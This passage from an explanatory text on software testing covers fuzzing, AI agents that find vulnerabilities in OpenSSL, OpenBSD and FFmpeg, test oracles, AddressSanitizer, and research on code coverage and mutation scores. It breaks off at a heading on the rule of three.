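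Böck tried not to use what he knew about the bug, but he still chose a vulnerable version of OpenSSL and fuzzed the part of the program that contained the fault. It is hard to say whether anyone would have built the same harness without that knowledge. He also points out that AFL was barely known when Heartbleed became public and probably couldn't yet have found it easily. His experiment shows that random mutation could find the bug once someone had supplied a harness that reached the faulty code and a way to detect the failure, but most people fuzzing software in early 2014 had neither.

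### Familiar failures in unexpected places

Nobody had anticipated these particular bugs, but the kinds of failure were mostly familiar. Wheeler notes that Heartbleed belonged to a well-known class of memory errors that many tools specifically looked for. Miller and colleagues found that experienced programmers already knew about the most common mistakes behind the crashes. One of the bugs had the same cause as a security hole that let a computer worm spread across the early internet.

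The history of OSS-Fuzz suggests that people usually identify a new kind of failure first and then program fuzzers to detect it. In December 2021, security teams were dealing with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that could let an attacker run commands on a server without causing a memory error. That month, Google announced improvements to OSS-Fuzz so that it would catch Log4Shell. In September 2022, Google announced that the service could search for more classes of vulnerability beyond memory corruption. The fuzzer could have produced a suitable input earlier, but it had no detector to flag the result as a failure.

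Still, a simple sign of failure can reveal causes that nobody had considered. The strangest crash in Miller's experiment occurred in a shell, the program that reads a user's typed commands. When the shell could not find a command, it repeated the text in an error message, and its printing routine treated part of that text as formatting instructions. The error message and the printing routine were both ordinary, but together they crashed the program. The researchers then turned to exploratory testing. They studied the cause and wrote a second input by hand that made most versions of the shell hang.

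A failure that leaves no visible sign is much harder to catch by fuzzing. If a fuzzer enters 29 February 1900 into the clinic's form, the form accepts it and the fuzzer moves on. Fuzzing can miss mistakes in permissions for the same reason, since a website that shows one patient another patient's records may otherwise run normally. Wheeler describes a real case in Apple's software for secure connections. The software checks certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, but it accepted certain invalid ones without crashing and so connected to websites it should have refused.

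Fuzzers can find some of these errors if they have something to compare the result with. The Fuzzing Project, which promotes fuzzing of free software, describes a test program that gave the same numbers to OpenSSL and another library and stopped whenever their answers differed. This revealed that one of OpenSSL's functions was calculating incorrectly. The method needs a second program that does the same job, and few clinics have a second website that enforces the right permissions to compare theirs with.

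### AI agents that read the code

Unlike fuzzers, AI agents now search for bugs by reading a program's source code and working out where it might go wrong. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with an AI system it had been running on the library since August 2025. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier (2026) quotes AISLE as saying that three of them dated from between 1998 and 2000, and that the code had already been fuzzed for millions of hours of computer time. OpenSSL rated one of the twelve high in severity, one moderate and ten low.

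The descriptions in OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* show that most of the twelve bugs were familiar kinds of fault. Nine involved misusing memory or pointers, which tell a program where in memory to find something. Another could make a program use far too much memory. The remaining two produced wrong results without a crash. One affected a tool for signing files, which lets others check that nobody has altered them. The tool could sign only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file and still report success. The other bug could leave the last few bytes of a message unencrypted.

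A fuzzer that looks for crashes could have triggered either fault without detecting it. A reader of the code can ask what a function is for and compare that with what it does. In the first case, the reader could also check the tool against OpenSSL's documentation, which described it as working differently. Agents can therefore find some of the logic errors that ordinary fuzzers miss. But unsigned and unencrypted data are well-known dangers in a cryptographic library, so these faults too were new instances of known kinds.

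Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe such a search more fully in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Their team at Anthropic gave the company's Claude Mythos Preview model a program's source code and a copy it could run in an isolated environment, with a short instruction to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then examined different files, starting with the most promising. Each agent read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and revised it if necessary. Another agent later reviewed the bug reports and filtered out trivial ones.

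Their oldest find was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The crash required several small mistakes to combine in code that the system normally never reached. They also found a 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg that fuzzers had missed. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

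These agents work much more like exploratory testers than fuzzers do, since they form an idea about the program and design a test for it. They also avoid the main weakness of the web-testing agents, which often reached a failure without recognising it. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. Address Sanitizer checks whether a suspected error is real, so the agent does not have to judge this itself. When the team used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search the Firefox browser, all 112 bugs it reported were real. By contrast, Ye and colleagues' agent had to judge for itself whether a website was malfunctioning, and most of its reports were false.

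Different agents sometimes find the same bugs. AISLE had found five of the seven vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in April 2026. Fort notes in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that Anthropic had independently reported one of these 63 days after AISLE did, and that other research groups had reported two more. But one agent can also find bugs that others miss. In September 2026 AISLE announced six vulnerabilities in curl, a program for transferring data, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. One agent's failure to find bugs is therefore weak evidence that another will find none.

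### The case for keeping fuzzers

Google's security team argues that fuzzing is still worthwhile alongside these agents. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) write that systems that rely only on agents often send programmers many false reports, which take time to investigate. They also argue that most projects could not afford to have the most capable models scan large bodies of code continuously. OSS-Fuzz is free to the projects that use it, and almost none of its reports are false.

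A fuzzer's reports are reliable because each comes with an input that makes the program fail. An agent that has to produce such an input can be just as reliable, as the Firefox results show. The difference is greatest for logic errors, where there is no crash to confirm a report. An agent may raise false alarms about these errors, while an ordinary fuzzer raises none because it cannot detect them.

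Cost is a stronger argument for fuzzing. Anthropic spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg and up to $20,000 on OpenBSD. At those prices, searching the 1,000 projects in OSS-Fuzz once would cost $10 million to $20 million, and programmers change the code every day. Cheaper models will reduce the cost, but a fuzzer can already repeat its search after each change for little more than the price of computers and electricity. The two methods also work well together. For example, a language model can write the harness while a fuzzer supplies billions of inputs.

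Finding bugs faster does not make software safer until someone fixes them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, maintainers, the people who look after each project, had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Many maintainers are volunteers with little time. Since July 2026, Google has used an AI agent called CodeMender to write repairs for some of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz discovers. CodeMender checks that each repair stops the crash without breaking the program's other functions, and for now a Google engineer also reviews it. The service covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs, so a maintainer who receives a report about a permission error still has to decide what the program should have allowed.

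## How a test recognises a failure

A computer can run a program billions of times, but somebody or something still has to decide whether each result is wrong. Software researchers call this the oracle problem. It is worst for programs that people write because they don't know the answer, which the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called "non-testable" in 1982. For example, an engineer who writes a program to calculate how a new bridge will sway in the wind has no table of correct answers to check it against.

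Weyuker herself recognised that her label is a little too strong. Testers can often tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense gives the example of a program that calculates cosines. Every cosine lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concern oracles based on a formal specification, and 245 concern those derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 deal with obvious failures such as crashes, and 56 with ways to manage without an automatic oracle. Research has therefore concentrated on formal specifications, which Barr and colleagues acknowledge practitioners seldom write.

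### Expected results and crashes

The clinic's tester used the most familiar kind of oracle, an expected result. She decided beforehand that the form should reject 30 February, then checked that it did. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner recalls first being taught that every test worked this way. The method can detect any failure that a tester can describe, but someone has to work out the right answer for each input.

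Fuzzers avoid this work by using what Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, a rule that holds for nearly all programs, such as "the program should not crash". Exceptions include programs designed to provoke crashes.

### Checking one answer against another

In differential testing, the method that exposed OpenSSL's calculation error, a tester gives the same input to several programs that should produce the same output. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* to test compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. Their tool, Csmith, writes a random program in the language C. Several compilers translate it, and the computer runs each translation and compares the results. If two translations print 7 and a third prints 9, the third compiler is probably at fault.

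In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 their highest priority. One version of GCC mistranslated a short program that compared 1 with 255, so the program's result was that 1 was greater.

Differential testing misses a mistake that all the programs make. An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs often shared errors. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, and they suggest this is because compilers represent code internally in very different ways. But they would have missed any mistake that every compiler made, because the compilers would still have agreed.

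The need for a reliable comparison also limits which inputs a tester can use. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may do anything, and 52 cases in which it may choose among several options. Two correct compilers can disagree about a program that depends on any of these, so Csmith has to avoid such programs. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson later relaxed Csmith's precautions in a tool called CsmithEdge. They could still use programs with uncertain meanings to check for crashes and hangs. CsmithEdge found seven mistranslation bugs that intensive testing with Csmith had missed, apparently because Csmith's precautions had excluded programs that would have exposed them.

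Metamorphic testing needs only one program. T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 1998, and Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain it with the sine function. Suppose a program reports that sin(12) is −0.5365. Few people know whether that is right, but mathematics guarantees that

sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*)

for every *x*. The tester therefore runs the program again on π − 12 and compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than a rounding error, the program is faulty. A computer can repeat this check on millions of random values without knowing the sine of any of them.

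The relation can also be an inequality. Segura and colleagues describe a test of a search engine in which adding a word to a query should never increase the number of results. A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the search engine passed.

A program can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. If a faulty program doubled every sine, its answers for 12 and π − 12 would still match. A second check, that no answer is below −1, could expose the fault, because the program would give about −1.07 for sin(12). Testers often combine several weak checks in this way.

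Metamorphic testing could also help the clinic, which has no second website to compare with its own. A tester could log in as one patient, open that patient's record, and then repeat the request while logged in as someone else. The website should refuse the second request, but the tester would only try this if they had already thought of checking permissions.

### How a sanitizer exposes a silent error

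Sanitizers add checks that stop a program as soon as it makes a memory error that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as Heartbleed. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes the sanitizer that Böck used, which Google released in 2011.

1. When the compiler translates the program, it inserts a check before nearly every instruction that reads or writes memory.
2. While the program runs, the tool keeps a marker for each group of eight bytes. A marker of 0 means that the program may use all eight. A number from 1 to 7 means that it may use only that many, counting from the start of the group, and a negative number means that it may use none.
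3. Whenever the program reserves a block of memory, the tool places a forbidden strip, called a redzone, on either side.
4. When the program releases a block, the tool marks the whole block as forbidden and delays its reuse. This catches code that tries to use the block after giving it up.
5. Before each read or write, the inserted check looks up the marker. If the memory is forbidden, the tool reports the error and stops the program.

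Suppose the clinic's program reserves ten bytes for the date 1985-03-17, one for each character. The date fills one group of eight bytes and the first two bytes of the next, so the markers are 0 and 2. If a faulty instruction calls for an eleventh byte, that byte is the third in the second group. The marker 2 permits access to only the first two, so the program stops. Without the sanitizer, the program would read whatever was stored there and continue.

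Earlier tools could detect many of the same errors, but slowly. The Chromium Blog (2011) reported that one of them, Valgrind, had helped find hundreds of significant bugs in Google's open-source browser, but made tests at least ten times slower, so some timed out. Valgrind made a standard set of programs run about 20 times slower, while Address Sanitizer added 73% to their running time on average. A fuzzer could therefore try more than eleven inputs with Address Sanitizer in the time it took to try one with Valgrind (20/1.73 ≈ 11.6). The comparison is not quite fair, because Valgrind also checks for some errors that Address Sanitizer does not.

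In its first ten months on Chromium, AddressSanitizer detected over 300 previously unknown bugs, including 210 in which the program used memory it had already released. Serebryany and colleagues name fuzzing and the browser's existing tests as the two main sources but do not say how many bugs came from each, so the total does not measure how much the tool improved fuzzing. The improvement was probably large, because fuzzers had been discarding inputs that triggered real faults without visible effects, and the sanitizer allowed them to report those faults.

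The tool still misses some memory errors. If a program reserves 100 bytes and then writes to position 500, the write may skip over the redzone and land in another block that the program is allowed to use. That block is marked as usable, so the tool reports no error.

### The list of failures in an open search

A fuzzer's search resembles scripted testing more than it first appears to, because someone has to choose the signs of failure beforehand. For example, the manual for LLVM's AddressSanitizer lists the errors the tool can detect: reading or writing outside a block of memory, using memory after it has been released or gone out of scope, releasing memory incorrectly, and, as an experimental feature, failing to release it.

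Even with better detectors, testers still need inputs that trigger the failure. The 16-year-old FFmpeg bug that Carlini and colleagues found made the program write outside a block of memory, which Address Sanitizer can detect. Triggering it required a single video frame with 65,536 slices, whereas ordinary video uses a handful. The fuzzers that missed it probably never produced such a frame.

Testers can avoid having to list failures by learning what a program normally does and flagging anything unusual. Barr and colleagues describe a tool called Daikon, which runs a program on many inputs and infers rules that held every time, such as that a total is never negative. Testers can then check whether a new version breaks any of these rules. This could reveal a kind of failure nobody had imagined, if it changes something Daikon measures. But if the clinic's website had sent birth dates to an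 advertising company from the start, the inferred rules would allow it. Daikon also infers many false rules. People can try to remove them, but in a study by Staats and colleagues, they misjudged half of the incorrect rules Daikon had inferred from a set of programs.

### What a human tester notices

A person can notice a failure that nobody predicted, as doctors do when they connect an unexpected illness with a new drug. *The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2012) provides good evidence for this. The researchers filmed eight professionals during 12 exploratory sessions at three software companies and asked them to think aloud. The testers recognised 88 failures without any written expected results.

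The researchers sorted the failures by the knowledge that mattered most in recognising them. In 41 cases this was knowledge of the particular system. One tester, for example, saw the date 1.1.1970 in a report field that should have been empty and recognised a fault she had met elsewhere in the same product. General knowledge of software was enough in 27 cases, such as crashes and badly laid-out pages. The other 20 required knowledge of the users' field. In one of these, an engineering program produced control files for concrete parts as well as steel ones, although the files were for machines that make steel parts. A tester who knew about construction saw at once that this was wrong.

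A Chalmers University summary of the study reports that testers found 20% of the failures by accident, in features they were not testing at the time. Itkonen and colleagues argue that writing down in advance everything that might go wrong would often be impractical. A person's expectations may become explicit only when something violates them, so describing a human tester as working from a list would be misleading.

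But in an experiment by Basili and Selby, testers recognised only 70% of the failures they could have observed. Recognising a failure can also require specialist knowledge. A tester who knew nothing about construction could have looked at the concrete parts' control files without seeing a problem. The failure must also be visible. Someone who tests the clinic's form by looking only at the screen will not see that the form sends data to an advertising company, however alert they are.

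Itkonen and colleagues studied testers whom managers considered especially good. Their study shows that skilled people can recognise unpredicted failures, but it doesn't show how often they miss failures or raise false alarms. The researchers counted only the failures that testers recognised, and they had no information on what later happened to the reported defects.

People are also slow at judging results. At one result a second for eight hours a day, it would take nearly 350 million people to check the 10 trillion inputs that OSS-Fuzz was running daily in 2017. Random inputs would slow them further, because nonsense is harder to judge than realistic data. Barr and colleagues describe work by Afshan and others that used a language model to make generated text more readable, which helped people judge the test results faster and more accurately.

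### Missed failures and false alarms

Barr and colleagues give exact definitions of the two ways an oracle can go wrong. Let *D*(*a*) mean that the oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and let *G*(*a*) mean that the behaviour is really correct. An oracle is sound if

*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*),

so that everything it accepts is correct and it misses no failures. It is complete if

*G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*),

so that it accepts everything correct and raises no false alarms. Either is easy to achieve alone. An oracle that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete, but both are useless. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

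Fuzzing needs an oracle that is very nearly complete. At 10 trillion tests a day, a detector that wrongly rejected one correct result in a million would produce about 10 million false reports. Serebryany and colleagues therefore worked to remove even rare mistakes from Address Sanitizer. In one case, it reported an error because the compiler had sped up a program by reading four bytes at once when the program needed only two bytes of a three-byte object. The read was harmless, so they changed the compiler to prevent the report. They say that the tool now has no false positives. But it is far from sound as a test of whether a program does what its users need, because it accepts every wrong answer that involves no memory error.

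A tester who runs a hundred tests in an afternoon can use a much less reliable oracle. If ten results look odd and nine turn out to be harmless, she has lost perhaps an hour and found one real failure. Such an oracle becomes a burden when a machine produces the reports and people have to check them, as with Ye and colleagues' web-testing agent. The extra checking may still be worthwhile if a missed failure could kill someone, but only if enough people are available to investigate the alarms and they keep taking the alarms seriously.

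## Code coverage and mutation scores

A tester who can recognise failures still has to decide when to stop looking for them. She can't compare the faults she has found with the total, because nobody knows how many faults a program contains. Programmers instead use measures such as how much of the program their tests run and how many deliberately planted faults the tests catch.

### What the measures count

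Code coverage is the share of a program's parts that a set of tests has executed. The three best-known versions differ in what they treat as a part:

line coverage = lines that the tests run ÷ all executable lines

branch coverage = branches that the tests take ÷ all branches

path coverage = paths that the tests follow ÷ all possible paths

A branch is one outcome of a decision, such as the "yes" side of "is the patient over 65?". A path is a route through the program from start to finish. Suppose a program makes 20 independent yes-or-no decisions. It has 40 branches, and two tests can cover them all, one answering yes every time and the other no. But it has 2²⁰ paths, or 1,048,576, and loops can add many more. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) point out in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* that few tools outside research measure path coverage.

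Coverage shows only that the tests ran the code, whereas mutation testing checks whether they would notice a mistake in it. A tool makes many copies of the program and puts one small fault in each, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus. Each faulty copy is a mutant. If at least one test fails on a mutant, testers say that the tests have killed it. The mutation score is

*K* / (*M* − *E*),

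where *K* is the number of mutants killed, *M* is the number made, and *E* is the number of equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original program. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give the example of a loop that counts upwards from 0 and stops when it reaches 10. A mutant that stops at "10 or more" does exactly the same thing, so no test can kill it.

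If 15 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill the other 85, the score is 100% with the equivalent mutants removed and 85% with them included. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) warns that the lower score leads developers to doubt tests that are adequate. No program can identify every equivalent mutant and checking by hand is slow, so researchers often take a shortcut. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that a mutant was equivalent if the developers' complete set of tests failed to kill it. In one program they classed 35% of the mutants as equivalent this way, which probably included some that better tests would have killed.

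### A worked example

Suppose the clinic charges $20 for a flu vaccination, but patients aged 65 or over get it free. A programmer writes this function:

```
fee = 20
if age > 65:
    fee = 0
return fee
```

The second line should say "65 or more" (>=). Because of the mistake, a patient aged exactly 65 has to pay.

A tester first tries a patient aged 70, and the function correctly returns 0. This test runs all four lines, so line coverage is already 100%. She then tries a patient aged 30, who is correctly charged $20. Her two tests cover both branches and both paths but miss the fault.

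Next, a mutation tool makes five mutants. It changes 20 to 21 in the first, changes 0 to 1 in the second, and deletes the third line in another. In the last two, it replaces > with < and with >=. The tester's two tests kill every mutant except the one with >=, which charges the same as the original at ages 30 and 70. To kill it, she needs to test age 65, the only age at which the two versions differ. When she looks up what a 65-year-old should pay, she finds that the mutant is right and the original is wrong.

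| Tests | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Path coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 70 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Ages 70 and 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Ages 70, 30 and 65, after the correction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Now suppose the clinic had also promised free vaccinations to pregnant patients, but the programmer forgot to code this rule. All four scores would remain at 100%, because the function has no line about pregnancy for the tests to miss, and no small change to the existing lines would reveal the omission. The tester could find it by comparing the function with the clinic's promises. Otherwise, the clinic may learn of it from a pregnant patient who was charged.

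### Do higher scores mean better tests?

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied whether tests with higher coverage catch more faults. They used five Java programs of between 80,000 and 724,000 lines, each with hundreds or thousands of tests written by its developers. From these tests they drew 31,000 random collections, called test suites, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured each suite's coverage and counted the mutants it killed.

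The researchers used a correlation that equals 1 if coverage and mutants killed put the suites in exactly the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across suites of different sizes, the correlation for line coverage was between 0.81 and 0.95 in the five programs. But a suite of 1,000 tests will usually run more lines and kill more mutants than a suite of 10 because it is larger. When the researchers compared only suites of the same size, the correlation fell in every program and was typically low to moderate. In Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped to about zero. In Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suites. Branch coverage and a stricter measure did no better than line coverage.

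Gopinath and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in the same year. They compared hundreds of open-source Java projects, using each project's own tests, and found that line coverage was a better predictor of the share of mutants killed than branch or path coverage. Test suite size added nothing to the prediction.

The two results are compatible, because coverage may help distinguish a well-tested project from a neglected one yet reveal little about which of two equally large test suites for the same program is better. Neither study measured real faults, so both results depend on the assumption that tests that kill mutants also catch the mistakes programmers make.

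### Mutants and real faults

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, tested this assumption on 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. Some faults had more than one such test, which gave 480 comparisons.

In 258 of the 480, or 54%, adding the new test did not increase line coverage. The old tests had already run the same lines and missed the fault. This figure probably exaggerates the weakness of coverage, because the sample includes only faults that the existing tests had missed.

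Mutants revealed many of the gaps that coverage had missed. In 153 of those 258 comparisons, the new test killed at least one mutant that the old tests had not. In this sense, 73% of the real faults had a matching mutant. For another 10%, the researchers thought that better rules for making mutants would help. In one of these faults, a programmer had searched for the first full stop in a name when the program needed the last. The researchers found no suitable kind of mutant for the remaining 17%.

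Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just and colleagues had not controlled for test suite size. They studied 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs, and drew 10,000 random suites for each fault and size. Most correlations between the mutation score and detection of the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when they held size constant.

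Yet the same data showed that a very high mutation score was useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring tenth of suites with all suites of the same size. The top suites were significantly better at detecting 138 of the Java faults and 59 of the C faults, with average improvements of 11% and 46% respectively. They were not significantly better at detecting the remaining faults, about a third of the total. One reason is that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault, so a suite can raise its score considerably by killing mutants unrelated to that fault.

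### Was it a mistake to hold size constant?

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argued that the attempt to remove the effect of test set size had itself produced misleading results. Their first objection is that holding the number of tests constant can remove part of the benefit that earlier researchers wanted to measure. Developers add tests to fill gaps they notice, such as a function that no test runs, rather than picking a set number of tests at random. Coverage may therefore help them find faults by prompting them to write more tests.

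Their second objection is statistical. A suite either detects a particular fault or does not, and when nearly all suites detect it, the mutation score has hardly any differences left to predict. Suppose there are *N* tests to choose from, of which *K* reveal the fault. If a researcher draws *n* of them at random, the probability that the suite detects the fault is

*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

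where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For one fault in the Closure compiler, *N* was 6,068 and *K* was 23. A suite containing 10% of the tests misses each revealing test with a probability of about 0.9, so it misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 0.09. About 91% of such suites therefore detect the fault.

If mutation scores follow a bell curve, the highest correlation that can occur is

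*r*<sub>max</sub> = exp(−*z*²/2) / √(2π*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *z* is the value that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds with probability *p*. Even at *p* = 0.5 the maximum is only about 0.8, and for the Closure suites it is 0.56. The correlation Chen and colleagues observed there was 0.31. By the usual standards that is weak, but it is more than half of what was possible.

This second objection is a serious problem for Papadakis and colleagues, who correlated scores with a yes-or-no outcome. It does not apply in the same way to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite killed. The first objection applies to both studies. Inozemtseva and Holmes still showed that coverage can be a poor way to choose between suites of equal size, but not that it is useless for deciding which test to write next.

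Chen and colleagues tested that use more directly. For each of the 231 Java faults, they picked tests one at a time from those the developers had written. One method kept a test only if it covered something new, and another only if it killed a new mutant. They compared each resulting set with the same number of tests chosen at random, and repeated the process 100 times.

Both methods detected more faults than random choice. Choosing by coverage worked at least as well as choosing by mutants until the tests had covered everything they could. After that, only mutants could still guide the choice. Using coverage first and then switching to mutants worked best. The experiment could only select from existing tests, and every fault had at least one test that revealed it. It therefore shows that these measures help people pick good tests, but not that someone writing new tests would think of the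 right one.

### Comparing fuzzers by coverage

Researchers who develop fuzzers often compare them by code coverage, because a fuzzer may run for a day without finding a bug. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) tested this practice by running 10 fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. It found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not strongly agree with ranking them by bugs found.

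Coverage can correlate strongly with the number of bugs found and still not identify the best fuzzer. Suppose three fuzzers cover 40%, 70% and 72% of a program and find 2, 9 and 7 bugs. The correlation is about 0.94, and the fuzzer with the lowest coverage finds the fewest bugs, but the one with the highest coverage doesn't find the most. Some of this disagreement may also be due to luck, since bugs are rare and a second count might rank the fuzzers differently.

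### The line that ran five million times

Tests can cover a line of code and still miss a bug in it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run a faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the bug that Claude Mythos Preview later found.

FFmpeg processes each video frame in small square blocks, which it groups into numbered slices. Before it smooths the edge between two blocks, it sometimes has to check whether both belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table with a slice number for every position. Each entry can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, and FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mean "no slice here".

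This works until a frame contains 65,536 slices. The numbering starts at 0, so the last slice is number 65,535, the same as the marker. When FFmpeg processes a block of that slice at the edge of the frame, it reads 65,535 from the table entry beyond the edge, treats a nonexistent block as a neighbour, and writes outside the memory it has reserved.

Carlini and colleagues trace the marker to 2003 and say that a rewrite in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. They don't consider the vulnerability critical, because an attacker could write only a few bytes and would struggle to use them. The bug was real, though, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg had thanked Anthropic for sending working patches.

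The faulty line counted as covered the first time it ran, so the other 4,999,999 runs added nothing to the score. Branch coverage would not have helped either, because ordinary videos contain neighbours both in the same slice and in different slices, so they exercise both branches. The failure depended on a number stored in memory. A frame with 30,000 slices runs the same code as one with 20,000, so a coverage-guided fuzzer would get no signal that it was getting closer to the failure.

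Mutation testing might have provided a hint. If a tool had changed the marker to 257, ordinary videos would probably have played as before, and the mutant would have survived. To kill it, a tester would have had to work out when the marker's value matters, but she might just as easily have dismissed the mutant as equivalent.

### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Google uses surviving mutants as suggestions for new tests and does not report a mutation score to its developers. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, explain that a full score would take too much computing and would be hard for developers to act on. When a developer submits a change, the system makes mutants only in the changed lines that tests already cover, at most one per line. It shows the developer and the reviewers no more than seven surviving mutants per file.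 Reviewers can ask for a test that kills a particular mutant, and developers can mark a mutant as not useful.

By 2021 the system had made nearly 15 million mutants. Petrović and colleagues compared projects that used it with projects where developers saw only line coverage. After seeing mutants, developers typically added or edited one block of test code before their change was approved, while those who saw only coverage typically changed none. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the fewer new mutants survived there later. Projects chose whether to take part, so some of the difference may reflect teams that already cared more about testing. Petrović and colleagues also examined past high-priority faults and concluded that the system would have flagged related mutants before the faults entered the code.

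Meta has used a language model to make mutants that imitate a particular kind of fault. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a written concern, in this case based on earlier privacy bugs.

1. The model rewrites a piece of code to include a similar privacy bug.
2. The system keeps the mutant only if it runs and all existing tests still pass, which means that they miss the planted bug.
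3. The model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original.
4. If not, the model writes a test intended to pass on the original code and fail on the mutant. The system runs the test on both to make sure.

In late 2024 Meta applied the system to 10,795 pieces of code from products including WhatsApp and Instagram. It produced 9,095 mutants that existing tests missed, classified 4,660 of them as not equivalent, and generated 571 new tests. 277 of the new tests did not increase line coverage, so a system that kept only tests that raised coverage would have discarded them. In trials with WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

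Equivalent mutants cause less trouble here than in a mutation score. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) explains that Meta keeps a test only if it kills its mutant, and that no test can kill an equivalent one. A wrong judgement in step 3 therefore wastes some computing or loses a possible test, but does not distort a score.

Foster and colleagues do not report how many real privacy bugs the new tests later caught. Each test will catch the bug that the model planted, but programmers may never make that mistake. Someone also has to describe the concern first, so the method mainly protects against new instances of known problems. Meta has since begun to generate "catching" tests, described in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026). The earlier tests pass when the system writes them and guard against future mistakes, whereas a catching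 test fails immediately, to expose a fault that is already there.

### When the score becomes a target

Coverage is most dependable when it is low. Tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run, so programmers can use a list of unexecuted lines to decide where to look next. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend this use of coverage, and Chen and colleagues' experiment supports it. A high score is less reliable evidence that the tests are thorough, as the FFmpeg bug and more than half of Just and colleagues' comparisons show.

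The score is even less informative when a manager demands a certain figure. A programmer can reach 100% line and branch coverage of the vaccination function by running it for ages 70 and 30 without checking the answers. These tests would pass even if the function charged everyone $1,000. Petrović and colleagues note that tests written only to raise coverage tend to be poor at detecting faults.

Mutation scores are harder to inflate, because a test has to check something to kill a mutant. But a programmer can still inflate them by copying the program's current output into the tests as the expected result. For the original vaccination function, the expected price for a 65-year-old would then be $20. That test kills the last mutant and raises the score to 100%, but it treats the fault as correct behaviour. The programmer can also label difficult mutants as equivalent. If the tests kill 80 out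 of 100 mutants and the programmer declares the other 20 equivalent, the score rises from 80% to 100% without any new tests.

Some industries require a fixed level of coverage. The US aviation standard DO-178B requires tests for the most critical aircraft software to achieve full coverage on a measure stricter than branch coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that this may add expense without necessarily improving quality. Their evidence for this is weak because few of their test suites reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies found a benefit only at such levels. They also drew tests at random from ordinary open-source projects, so their results provide little evidence about the careful testing engineers do when they must account for every decision in an aircraft's software.

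## What a search that finds nothing shows

A search that finds no failures provides some evidence that failures aren't frequent, because frequent ones would probably have turned up. Under certain conditions, testers can calculate how frequent the failures they missed might be.

### The rule of three

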